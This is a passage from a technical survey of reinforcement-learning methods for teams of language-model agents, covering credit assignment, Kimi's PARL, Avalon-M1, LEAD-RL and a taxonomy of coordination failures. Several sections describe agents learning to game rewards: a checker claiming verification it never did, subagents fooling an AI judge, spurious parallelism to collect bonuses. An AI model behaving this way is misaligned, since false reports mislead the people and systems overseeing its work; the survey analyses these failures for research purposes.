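With eight 1.7-billion-parameter agents, TeamTR scored 87.9% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 58.7% for updates based on old rollouts. With three 8-billion-parameter agents, TeamTR scored 88.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.1% for updates based on old rollouts, and used about 11% more tokens. Both parts of the method mattered, since the three-agent team's accuracy fell to 68.3% when Xie and colleagues kept the new rollouts but removed the limit on each change.

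These results support TeamTR better than the formula does. The constant c depends on the discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The penalty for an update is γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible gain from an update of that size. When γ is above one half, the penalty exceeds that gain, so the formula cannot guarantee that an update helps. Xie and colleagues recommend using the bound they calculate during training as a diagnostic. The theory also assumes that agents take turns, so it does not cover the common arrangement in which several subagents work in parallel.

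Sequential Agent Tuning (*SAT*; Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that act at the same time. It reuses the rollouts from the start of the stage, but gives less weight to steps that the partly updated team would be less likely to take. This reduces sampling but introduces some bias.

The headline claim for this method, that three 4-billion-parameter models beat the much larger Qwen3-32B on two years of the AIME, is doubtful. The paper's text gives the team 70.3% on AIME 2024, but its main table gives 86.3%. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4%. The averages in another table fit the lower figure, which would mean the team did worse than Qwen3-32B on that test.

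### One set of weights or several

The roles in a team can share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts, or each role can have its own weights. With shared weights, what one role learns is available to all of them, but an update that helps a coder may hurt a tester. Separate weights avoid this conflict, but each role then learns only from its own experience.

Neither shared nor separate weights are consistently better. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, separate weights did better in programming, where writing code and writing tests are quite different jobs. In mathematics, where the roles overlap more, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 39.6% on OlympiadBench with shared weights and 35.2% with separate weights. Feng and colleagues found that separate weights did better in mathematics with 4-billion-parameter models (61.1% against 59.0%) and shared weights with 8-billion-parameter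 models (62.3% against 60.7%).

Separate weights also let a developer use a strong model only where it is needed. When Feng and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter verifier with 3-billion-parameter search and answering agents, the team performed almost as well as one made entirely of 7-billion-parameter models, at 41.8% lower cost.

However, specialised agents come to depend on their partners. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the trained weights of the two Plan-Path agents, success fell from 96% to 6%. In the TeamTR experiments, even replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with a much stronger 8-billion-parameter one immediately lowered performance on AIME 2024 by 18%. Briefly training the new agent to behave like the old one avoided most of the drop.

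Findings about teams with separate weights therefore apply less well to amplify-and-distill, because those teams partly learn ways of working that are specific to particular partners.

### What a shared score teaches each agent

Suppose a team has an orchestrator, a finder that looks up a figure, and a checker that is meant to compare the figure with the original document. The team attempts the same question four times.

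| Rollout | Finder | Checker | Team reward | Shared advantage | Checker's counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right figure | Claims a check it never made | 1 | +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2 | Wrong figure | Reports the error, but the orchestrator ignores it | 0 | −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 3 | Wrong figure | Claims a check it never made | 0 | −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 4 | Wrong figure | Finds and corrects the error | 1 | +1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |

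The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the winning rollouts an advantage of +1 and the losing ones −1. With shared credit, all three agents in a rollout get the same advantage. Training therefore makes the checker's false claim in rollout 1 more likely and its correct warning in rollout 2 less likely.

This is noise, and it can average out with enough rollouts. In the table, false claims and real checks each earn +1 once and −1 once, so the checker learns nothing about honesty from this batch. Over thousands of rollouts, real checks should catch more errors than false claims do, and training should come to favour them, because shared credit on average favours whatever raises the team's score. But it may take a great many rollouts to distinguish one agent's contribution from the good and bad luck of all the others. And if a false claim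 doesn't affect the score, more rollouts won't remove it.

The last column shows counterfactual credit, which is the team's reward minus the reward it would have earned without that agent, with everything else unchanged. In rollout 1 the answer would have been right anyway, so the checker gets no credit. The checker changed the result only in rollout 4. Applying the usual GRPO formula to these credits gives rollout 4 an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. False claims now become less likely and real checks more likely overall, even though the ignored warning in rollout 2 still counts against the checker.

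Shared credit can also reward an agent that does very little. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines this in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to approach a problem and another does the reasoning. The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding its steps from the model's attention and seeing how much the later text changed. After joint training, the reasoning agent had less influence than before any training. Adding instructions against trivial replies improved the result by only 0.6 points and did not restore the agent's original influence. An agent whose partner usually succeeds alone gets the same reward whether it helps or not, and it is less likely to spoil the result if it contributes little.

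### Measuring a contribution by removing it

Counterfactual credit predates teams of language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, credit the idea to a 2018 paper by Foerster and colleagues on a method called COMA. COMA trains a central critic, a network that estimates how good any combination of actions is. It then compares the critic's estimate for the action an agent took with the average estimate over that agent's alternatives, holding its partners' actions fixed. Liu and colleagues point out that such central critics scale poorly when the number of possible actions is very large, as it is when every action is a piece of text.

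Li and colleagues avoid the critic by running the task again without the agent. Their method is called counterfactual credit policy optimization, or CCPO. A thinker writes some reasoning, and a solver reads it and gives the answer. The thinker's credit is

Δ = R(thinker and solver) − R(solver alone)

The second term comes from asking the solver the same question directly. Because the thinker's text cannot influence that run, subtracting its result doesn't change the direction of training on average. It also reduces noise if the solo result reflects the question's difficulty well enough. The solver has no such baseline, because a team without a solver gives no answer. Its reward instead combines the results of the two runs. An orchestrator that writes the final answer has the same problem.

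CCPO's benefits were modest. On MATH-500, it beat shared credit by 1 to 2.2 points with all four models that Li and colleagues trained with GRPO. Results on other tests were mixed. On the AMC 2023 competition, CCPO raised one model's score from 20% to 35% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, it lowered one model's MATH-500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. CCPO also used extra computation for its solo runs, so the comparisons don't show that counterfactual credit is the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

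Removing one agent at a time has a blind spot. Suppose that two subagents independently find the fact that the team needs. Without either one, the other would still have supplied it, so each gets a credit of zero. The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, deals with this by considering every possible subset of the team. For agent m in a team N, it is

φₘ = Σ w(S) × [v(S with m) − v(S)]

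The sum runs over all subsets S that exclude m, v is the reward a subset would earn, and w(S) = |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!. Each of the two subagents has a Shapley value of one half. Computing these values is impractical for large teams, since ten agents have 1,024 subsets.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, which is named after the Shapley value but in practice assigns credit by removing one worker at a time, as CCPO does. Like CCPO, it therefore gives no reward to a second agent that confirms what the first one found, so it doesn't encourage the redundancy that defenders of HCH count on.

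SHARP reduces the effect by rewarding each agent for the team's result, its own marginal credit, and the share of its tool calls that were valid. The planner earns credit in proportion to the average positive credit of its workers, so it gains when they are indispensable, which is not quite the same as dividing the task well.

SHARP averaged 32.6% across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, an earlier method that gives all the agents the same reward, and 27.9% for a single agent trained with GRPO. The share of subagents that made the result worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

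Credit for individual messages is much rarer. In May 2026, Zhang found only one method among the 84 works he had collected that explicitly estimated the counterfactual value of a message, although LEAD-RL also gives credit to individual reports. All these rules treat the team's score as correct. When a weak judge supplies that score, the choice of rule can also affect how agents learn to exploit the judge.

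### Avalon-M1

The most ambitious published test of plain shared credit is probably *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which the company General Reasoning released in November 2026. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a whole organisation, using a method they call reinforcement learning from collective rewards (RLCR).

In Avalon, the orchestrator, called the CEO, receives the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a quantitative analyst. It writes each specialist's job description, chooses its tools and can fire it. All the agents run on the same weights, so specialists differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen. They share files and communicate through a Slack-like message board. Any agent can also read the full record of a teammate's work, so the CEO has more information than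 the short reports that most orchestrators receive.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on 38,374 example records generated by another model, GLM-5.2. Each of the 200 training steps that followed worked roughly like this:

1. The system chose tasks from a pool of 147 environments, which included mathematical proofs, software projects, financial simulations and research. It favoured environments where scores were changing quickly.
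2. For each task it set a limit on the number of specialists. A fifth of the rollouts had a limit of zero, so the CEO worked alone.
3. Organisations made 16 attempts at each task. The total reward of an attempt was the sum of everything its agents had earned.
4. In most environments, the system compared the 16 totals as in GRPO and applied the resulting advantage to every token that every agent had written in that attempt.

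The single advantage had a few exceptions. An agent received a small penalty when its tool call failed, and the system ignored text in which an agent repeated itself endlessly. Otherwise, the method did not estimate any one agent's contribution.

A time limit encouraged the agents to work in parallel. It started at two hours per attempt and rose to just over five by the end of training. The researchers concentrated on tasks that give credit for partial progress, such as for the share of tests a program passes, so that a faster team could earn more reward before time ran out. They calculated the time from a fixed model of how long each step should take, so a busy computer did not count against a team. Teams earned no extra reward for finishing early.

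Over the 200 steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, so shared credit can train useful teams of up to nine agents. Large batches may be part of the reason, since they help average out the luck of individual agents. Steps used 200 groups of attempts at first and as many as 900 later. Zarov and colleagues also cite older work outside language models in which agents trained on the team's reward alone did as well as those trained with special methods for assigning credit. They present Avalon-M1 as a baseline for further research, and it is still unknown whether individual credit would have done better at this scale.

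The researchers deducted reward from any organisation that hired fewer specialists than its limit allowed, and the deduction grew with each unfilled position. They did this to make the model learn to work in organisations at all. But it also gave an Avalon CEO a reason to hire eight specialists even for a task that three could have done better, so the size of the teams is not evidence that the extra agents were useful.

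## Should every agent be trained, or only the one that delegates?

Avalon-M1's training changes every agent in the organisation, whereas Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator but not its subagents. The choice matters for the comparison with amplify-and-distill because a subagent whose weights never change cannot learn to please the level above it or to do its own job better.

### The case for freezing the subagents

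In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi Team gives two reasons for training only the orchestrator. First, whether the final answer is right does not show how well each subagent did, so it is hard to assign credit. Second, training is unstable when all the agents are changing at once. TeamTR addresses this instability by collecting new rollouts after every update, which takes a lot of compute when a rollout involves dozens of agents.

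Freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator takes less compute. The subagents run on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training. The orchestrator reads their reports much as it would read a search result, and the update covers only what the orchestrator wrote. If a checker claims a check it never made and the team still wins, training does not make the false claim more likely, because the checker's weights don't change. The orchestrator could still learn to accept unverified claims more readily. Freezing therefore removes the credit problem for the subagents but not for the orchestrator, which may make many decisions in one rollout.

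In amplify-and-distill, the copies of X improve while H's way of splitting questions stays the same. Freezing the subagents reverses this, so only the agent in H's position learns. A developer can narrow the difference by replacing the subagents between stages of training. The Kimi Team did this, though mainly to save computation, training the orchestrator first with small subagents and later with larger ones.

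### How PARL works

The Kimi Team calls its method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. As in GRPO, the update compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task. The reward for each attempt is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

- r_perf scores the final result.
- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents.
- r_finish rewards it according to how many of the assigned subtasks the subagents complete.

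The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the two auxiliary rewards.

r_parallel is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. A model that works well alone but delegates poorly will at first score higher by not delegating, so training makes delegation rarer before the model has learned to do it well.

But rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents can lead to spurious parallelism, in which it starts many of them without usefully dividing the task. To discourage this, the Kimi Team added r_finish, which rewards completed assignments, since subagents won't complete vague or impossible ones. This only partly works, because subagents also complete trivial assignments. Gandhi and colleagues saw this in their recursive agents, which launched many easy subtasks when the bonus depended on how many succeeded.

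The Kimi Team therefore lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, because otherwise training could favour a worse orchestrator. Suppose that both weights are 0.3 and that each auxiliary reward can be at most 1 (the Kimi Team's own values may differ). An orchestrator that works alone and is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.6. Another starts ten pointless subagents, all of which finish, and is right only 40% of the time. It receives 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0, so training favours it. With both weights at zero, the two receive 0.6 and 0.4, and training favours the better one. According to Kimi's launch announcement, the method encourages parallelism early on and gradually shifts towards task success.

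Lowering the weights removes the reward for useless subagents, but an orchestrator that has already learned to start ten subagents will start fewer only if the extra ones lower its score or use up a limited budget.

PARL does set a budget, but the unit is critical steps, which count the steps on the longest path through the work. The orchestrator's progress divides into stages. In each stage t it either acts itself or starts a group of subagents that run at the same time, and the total is

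critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t)

Suppose a task needs 60 search steps. The table shows four ways to do it, counting one step for the orchestrator to start a group of subagents.

| Division of the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does it all | 60 | 60 |
| Three subagents take 10, 12 and 38 steps | 61 | 39 |
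| Three subagents take 20 steps each | 61 | 21 |
| The same, plus five useless subagents taking 4 steps each | 81 | 21 |

With a limit of 30 critical steps, only the last two finish in time, so the limit favours an even division of the work. It also gives the orchestrator a reason to delegate that remains after λ₁ reaches zero. But it doesn't discourage the five useless subagents, which raise total work by a third. They would also raise the ratio of total to critical steps, which some researchers report as a speedup, from 2.9 to 3.9.

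The training tasks also encourage delegation. The Kimi Team wrote prompts that call for searching many sources at once, following several lines of reasoning, reading long documents or downloading many files. The prompts do not tell the orchestrator to delegate, but a single agent can hardly finish such tasks within the limit.

Accuracy and average parallelism rose during training. The trained team scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. A lone agent that could clear its context when it filled up scored 74.9%, so much of the team's advantage may come from having more context to work with. On WideSearch, where the task is to compile large tables of facts, the team scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The team also took at most a third as long as the single agent to reach a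 given score on WideSearch, and at best less than a quarter as long.

These figures compare a team with a single agent, so they do not separate the effect of PARL from the effect of having subagents. They also cannot show whether trained subagents would have done better than frozen ones.

### What later releases disclose

Moonshot has kept the approach in the next version. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, sums up the design as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach". It gives clear accountability and stable training as the reasons, and lists the same three rewards. It defines serial collapse slightly differently, as giving all the work to one subagent, but the definitions are close in practice because a single subagent doing everything takes about as many critical steps as an orchestrator working alone.

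A later help page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, covers the K3 model and also lists PARL as the training method. It gives the same limits on subagents and steps as for K2.6, and the same reduction in critical steps that Moonshot reported for K2.5, by a factor of 3 to 4.5, so that figure may be carried over. Product pages like these are evidence of what Moonshot chose to do, but only weak evidence that it was the better choice.

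DeepSeek's recent release is even less informative. When it announced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek attributed the results to new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning. According to the model card, the later training used the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and then on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's corrections to its own attempts. The algorithms were unchanged. DeepSeek changed the data, mainly by automatically creating many more agent tasks and environments. The same recipe could be used with tasks for single agents, teams or both, so the model's success isn't evidence for or against training subagents.

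### Other orchestrators trained alone

Academic researchers have also trained only the orchestrator. An early example in Zhang's survey is Puppeteer, whose central orchestrator learns which agent to call next. Newer systems focus on two problems that remain when the subagents are frozen, which are judging the orchestrator's individual decisions and covering the cost of running the subagents during training.

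*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first. Its orchestrator works towards one milestone at a time. For each milestone, it plans the subtasks and their dependencies, and assigns each subtask to a frozen agent. To judge a decision, the system returns to that point in a finished rollout, makes a different decision, and reruns everything after it. The alternatives share the same history, so differences in their results better reflect the decision itself.

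A decision's main reward depends on how many of the n rollouts that follow it succeed. It is the estimated probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n attempts. One success in one attempt earns about 0.83 and four in four earn 0.996, so the reward reflects the amount of evidence as well as the success rate. However, two in four earn about 0.92, so a decision that works half the time is rewarded only slightly less than one that always works. Further rewards favour low cost and feasible plans. On seven benchmarks, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It also worked with agents that were not used in its training, which is an advantage of not training the two levels together.

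*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained only the orchestrator, because the subagents were commercial models from several companies that the researchers could not train. The orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter model, splits a task and sends each part to one of nine subagents, whose prices differ by a factor of more than 100. A right answer receives a reward between 0.9 and 1, depending on the cost, and a wrong one receives at most 0.1, so an expensive right answer still scores far higher than a cheap wrong one. The researchers also hid the subagents' names and reshuffled their labels for every task, so the orchestrator had to choose among them based on their results. The system averaged 77.0% on 13 benchmarks, about 16% better than the strongest hand-designed workflow, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question.

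Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train the orchestrator without running the subagents, which used up to ten times fewer tokens. They collect intermediate results from past team runs, arrange them into better and worse pairs, and use the pairs to train a reward model, OrchRM, that scores the orchestrator's choices. But because the orchestrator is trained on these scores instead of on task results, with enough training it might learn to write plans that score well but that subagents can't use.

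### The case for training both levels

An orchestrator with frozen subagents has to work around their weaknesses. If the subagents tend to report one figure when sources disagree, the orchestrator can learn to send two of them to look, but it cannot teach them to report the disagreement. Frozen subagents also cannot learn to make better use of assignments as the orchestrator learns to write them more precisely. Training both levels allows each to adapt to the other.

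Training only the orchestrator creates a further problem when one model plays every role, because the orchestrator's weights change and the subagents' do not. In the finished product, the developer must either give the subagents the new weights, which leaves the orchestrator with subagents it never worked with in training, or keep the old weights for them and run two versions of the model.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained both levels, the planner and the workers that search the web for it, in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (MATPO). One 14-billion-parameter model plays both roles, which share credit during training. The team scored 42.6% on the text questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, compared with 32.2% for a single agent trained with GRPO. It also beat the single agent by 2.9 and 7.4 points on two other benchmarks. Mo and colleagues did not compare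 MATPO with training the planner alone, so their results are stronger evidence for trained teams in general than for training both levels.

Their examples also include a failure that better workers would not fix. A planner sometimes noticed a problem in a worker's report, then dropped its objection and kept searching in the wrong direction. Mo and colleagues suspect this happened because the system presented each report to the planner as a message from the user, and language models tend to go along with users.

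Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *WideSeek-R1*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model as both the orchestrator and up to ten parallel subagents, with shared credit. On WideSearch, the trained team scored 40.0%, compared with 31.2% before training. When they mixed trained and untrained models, a trained orchestrator with untrained subagents improved about as much on this measure as an untrained orchestrator with trained subagents, so training either role alone seems worthwhile. Trained subagents helped more than a trained orchestrator on stricter measures that require a whole row or table to be correct. The best team had trained models in both roles.

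Xu and colleagues conclude that joint training is necessary, but their test shows only that both roles had learned something useful. All the trained models came from the same joint training run and were only swapped afterwards, so the test doesn't show how good an orchestrator would have become if it had spent the whole run learning to use frozen subagents. Zhao and colleagues' experiment on Plan-Path is stronger evidence for joint training, because they trained the roles separately and the combined team did far worse than one trained together. However, that experiment used a small model on a puzzle, with two specialised roles.

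Xu and colleagues also found some of the problems that worried the Kimi Team. They describe a common failure in which the orchestrator keeps starting subagents without improving the answer. This is spurious parallelism, and it occurs even though their system doesn't reward parallelism. One cause is that a rollout with many subagents contains much more text to learn from, so it can dominate the update when all the agents are trained jointly. To prevent this, they divide each rollout's influence by its number of agents. PARL should avoid this particular problem because its updates exclude the subagents' text.

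They also had to stop subagents from starting their own subagents, because this nesting severely destabilised training. Gandhi and colleagues did train teams with several levels, but they rewarded each agent for its own subtask. Shared credit may be harder to use in a tree as deep as HCH.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of shared credit, but they kept it because they thought the agents might exploit more complicated rules.

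### LEAD-RL's gate

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more complicated method, LEAD-RL, which trains both the orchestrator and its subagents but changes how it credits each subagent for the team's success or failure. The same model is used for every role, including a verifier that checks each report before it reaches the orchestrator. The orchestrator can start up to 16 subagents in a rollout.

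For each question, the team makes four attempts, and a right answer earns 1. The system computes the usual team advantage A, which goes unchanged to the orchestrator. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then gives each subagent's report one of three labels:

- helpful, if the report supplies accurate and well-supported information that advances the search, which includes ruling out a plausible wrong answer
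- harmful, if it makes a confident and seriously misleading claim, for instance by inventing evidence or presenting a guess as established fact
- neutral, in all other cases, including an honest failure to find anything and a correct guess without support

The judge sees the question, the reference answer, the subagent's assignment and report, and extracts from the subagent's tool outputs. It does not see the orchestrator's answer or whether the team succeeded. If the judge gives a helpful or harmful label with confidence below 0.8, the system changes the label to neutral.

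The label controls a gate on the advantage. Helpful reports keep only positive advantages, harmful reports keep only negative ones, and neutral reports keep whatever the team got:

g = max(A, 0) for a helpful report, A for a neutral one, and min(A, 0) for a harmful one

The table shows the result when the team advantage is +1 or −1.

| Report | Team succeeds (A = +1) | Team fails (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
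| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The system then divides by the number of subagents with a nonzero gated advantage, so that large teams don't dominate the update, and multiplies by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training.

The gate prevents the two most obvious errors of shared credit. Training no longer makes a misleading report more likely because the orchestrator happened to ignore it, or a useful report less likely because the orchestrator wasted it. The gate is simpler than counterfactual credit because it doesn't require running the team again without a particular report. Unlike counterfactual credit, it measures whether the report was good evidence, regardless of what the orchestrator did with it.

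Wu and colleagues describe the labels as a filter on credit, not an extra reward, but in practice the two are more similar than that suggests. Suppose the team advantage is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, whatever a particular subagent writes. A report labelled neutral then has an average advantage of 0, one labelled helpful +0.5, and one labelled harmful −0.5. Training therefore pushes subagents towards reports that the judge labels helpful, even though the label never adds to the team's reward. A subagent that learned to fool the judge would benefit in the same way.

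The gate has little effect when a subagent honestly reports uncertainty. A subagent that lists several candidates without choosing one gets a neutral label, and training makes that behaviour less likely if the team then fails.

### Four ways to train one team

Wu and colleagues compared four versions of a team on BrowseComp, using Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters. All four began with supervised training on example records. One version had no further training, and the other three then had reinforcement learning on the same data. In the table, "orchestrator-only" means that the subagents were kept fixed, and "shared-credit" means that every agent received the team advantage.

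| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 72.50% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator-only | 70.39% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Joint, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

LEAD-RL has the best result in every column. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve accuracy, whether it trained one level or both. Under shared credit, helpful reports became noticeably rarer and harmful ones slightly more common.

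The differences in accuracy are small, and Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score near 72% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone. The 2.49-point gap between LEAD-RL and shared credit could be real, but the 0.61-point gap between shared credit and orchestrator-only training could easily be due to chance. Reinforcement learning also added little to the final score. The same model scored 58.0% in a team before any of this training, and the supervised stage accounts for 14.5 of the 15.5 points it gained.

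The runs also differed in length. Wu and colleagues logged 60 updates for LEAD-RL, but only 35 for orchestrator-only training and 34 for shared credit. They used the same validation questions to choose a checkpoint from each run, and had more checkpoints to choose from in the longer LEAD-RL run. At update 30, LEAD-RL and shared credit were about equally accurate on their training questions, at 55.2% and 55.1%, although these figures are noisy. The orchestrator-only run was at 50.1%.

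The difference in efficiency was much clearer at that point. LEAD-RL used about 132 critical steps per question, compared with 226 for shared credit and 296 for orchestrator-only training. The reward does not count steps, so a plausible explanation is that more reliable reports save the orchestrator from searching again, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. After about 50 updates, LEAD-RL's critical steps began to rise faster without a lasting gain in accuracy, so the method may only delay the increase in steps.

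DeepSeek V4 Pro labeled the reports using the same kind of rubric that LEAD-RL used in training, so a higher share of helpful reports partly reflects the subagents learning to write what this model labels helpful. Another model, or people, would need to assess the reports to show that they improved. The accuracy score is less affected by this problem because it depends on matching a short reference answer.

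This objection does not apply to the fall in helpful reports under shared credit, from 27.1% to 21.2%, because that version was never trained on the labels. That fall is probably the most informative result in the table. The 0.9-point rise in harmful reports under shared credit is less convincing. In the orchestrator-only version, the share of harmful reports changed by 1.7 points although the subagents were not trained. If the test also used the original subagents, that change came from different assignments or from chance. The smaller rise under shared credit could easily have the same causes.

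In all four versions, between 58% and 66% of reports were neutral, so LEAD-RL still relies on shared credit for more than half of its subagents' reports.

LEAD-RL's judge has access to the reference answer, which limits what the method can show about amplify-and-distill. The judge can often use that answer to recognize when a confident report is misleading. On the questions that amplify-and-distill is meant for, the judge would have no reference answer and might label a persuasive false report as helpful.

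Orchestrator-only training and joint training with shared credit were about equally accurate, but joint training needed fewer critical steps, so the comparison doesn't settle whether developers should train subagents. The comparison also doesn't test PARL, because its orchestrator-only version rewarded only correct answers and left out PARL's auxiliary rewards and gradual move to larger subagents. To compare PARL and LEAD-RL properly, researchers would need to run each several times on the same model, with the same amount of computation.

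The comparison shows that joint training can leave a team's accuracy about the same while its subagents' reports get worse. For amplify-and-distill, that decline matters more than a point or two of accuracy, because a developer might want to train a model on the answers to subquestions as well as on the final answers. The shared-credit team's reports would be poorer training examples than those the team wrote before reinforcement learning.

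## Does training remove the coordination failures that prompting leaves?

Besides giving misleading reports, agents in a team repeat finished work, misread their assignments, ignore one another and stop too early. Judging whether training removes these failures requires a list of them and a count of how often they occur in teams that have only been prompted.

### Fourteen failures of prompted teams

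In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, or full records of a team's work, from seven open-source systems for programming, mathematics and general assistance. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

Six experts read about 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and recorded what went wrong without starting from a list of expected failures. Three annotators then refined the failure definitions until their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). OpenAI's o1 model used these definitions to label the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was lower, at a kappa of 0.77.

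The result is a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in three groups. The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of tasks.

| Group | Share | Most common failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is done (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) | A user asked for a word game without a fixed word bank, and the team delivered one with a fixed list |
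| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) | One agent knew what format a username needed but didn't tell its supervisor, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing |
| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | A chess program passed review because it compiled, although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess |

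Some of these failures, such as repeating a step, can also happen to an agent working alone. The two that most clearly need a second agent, withholding information and ignoring a teammate's input, make up less than 3% of the total. That figure is uncertain because an agent that lacks a fact behaves much the same whether a teammate withheld it, the agent ignored it, or the system cut it from the agent's context.

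Nobody had trained these teams on a shared reward, and no agent gained anything by failing. This supports the critics of HCH who think members of a hierarchy can share a goal and still fail because each knows too little about what the others need. Cemri and colleagues similarly point out that agents failed to pass on information even when they shared a framework and wrote to each other in plain language. They attribute this to poor "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else knows and needs.

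Most of the traces come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages probably don't describe current teams. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, 100 times with each of two open models. Agents ignored a teammate's input in 42 runs with the weaker model and 2 with the stronger one, but teams repeated finished steps in 97 and 96 runs respectively. A better model can therefore prevent most failures of one kind without any training in teamwork, while hardly affecting another.

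### What better prompts and workflows fixed

Cemri and colleagues tried two remedies on ChatDev. They first rewrote the agents' instructions so that only a superior could end a discussion and reviewers looked for edge cases specific to the task. They then changed the workflow so that the program went back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the team had addressed every review comment.

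They also tried two remedies on MathChat, in which a pair of agents solves mathematics problems. One was a clearer prompt with a section on verification. The other replaced the pair with a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
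| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| MathChat with GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| MathChat with GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain was only from 8 to 13 successes on 32 small programs, so most of the programs still failed with the new workflow. With GPT-4, the new MathChat team was not reliably better than the old one.

The o1 annotator also counted failures before and after these changes. Most kinds became rarer, and the new workflows helped more than the new prompts. But neither eliminated the failures, and Cemri and colleagues conclude that reliable teams will need deeper changes. One they suggest is reinforcement learning that rewards actions suited to an agent's role and penalizes inefficient ones.

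### What a clean test would need

The cleanest test of that suggestion would repeat the same failure count before and after training. Researchers would run one team on a fixed set of tasks, train it, and run it again on the same tasks. Annotators would label the failures without knowing which traces came from which version. As a control, the same model would train alone for as long and then join an untrained team. Without this control, a drop in failures might only mean that the model had become more capable, as in the ChatDev comparison.

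Cemri and colleagues counted failures before and after changes to prompts and workflows, but not before and after training. The training experiments closest to the clean test measured accuracy or other kinds of behaviour instead. LEAD-RL's labels cover the quality of subagents' reports, but not repeated steps, missing checks or ignored messages. The evidence that training removes the 14 failures is therefore indirect.

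There is also reason to expect an outcome reward to remove only some coordination failures. In a small sample of ChatDev and MetaGPT runs (MetaGPT also simulates a software company), withheld information and failure to notice that the task was done appeared only in runs that failed. A reward for success should discourage both. Missing or incomplete checks appeared in 10% of both ChatDev's successes and its failures, and in 16.7% of MetaGPT's successes against 5.6% of its failures. These percentages probably rest on only 10 to 20 runs each. Still, if a team often succeeds without checking its work, rewarding success would do little to train it to check.

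Yang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *MAESTRO*, compared one team before and after training, but they measured accuracy rather than coordination failures. In each round, several agents propose solutions, and a central agent picks one and sends it to the others with a short justification. Only the central agent was trained. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.8 percentage points on six benchmarks, including from 59.2% to 62.9% on MATH.

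Since the agents proposing solutions kept their old weights, the gain must come from better choices by the central agent, or from messages that led the others to better proposals. That fits the verification group in the taxonomy. But the figures don't include how often the central agent still passed over a correct solution, so we can't tell how much of the problem training removed.

### What MAPoRL compared

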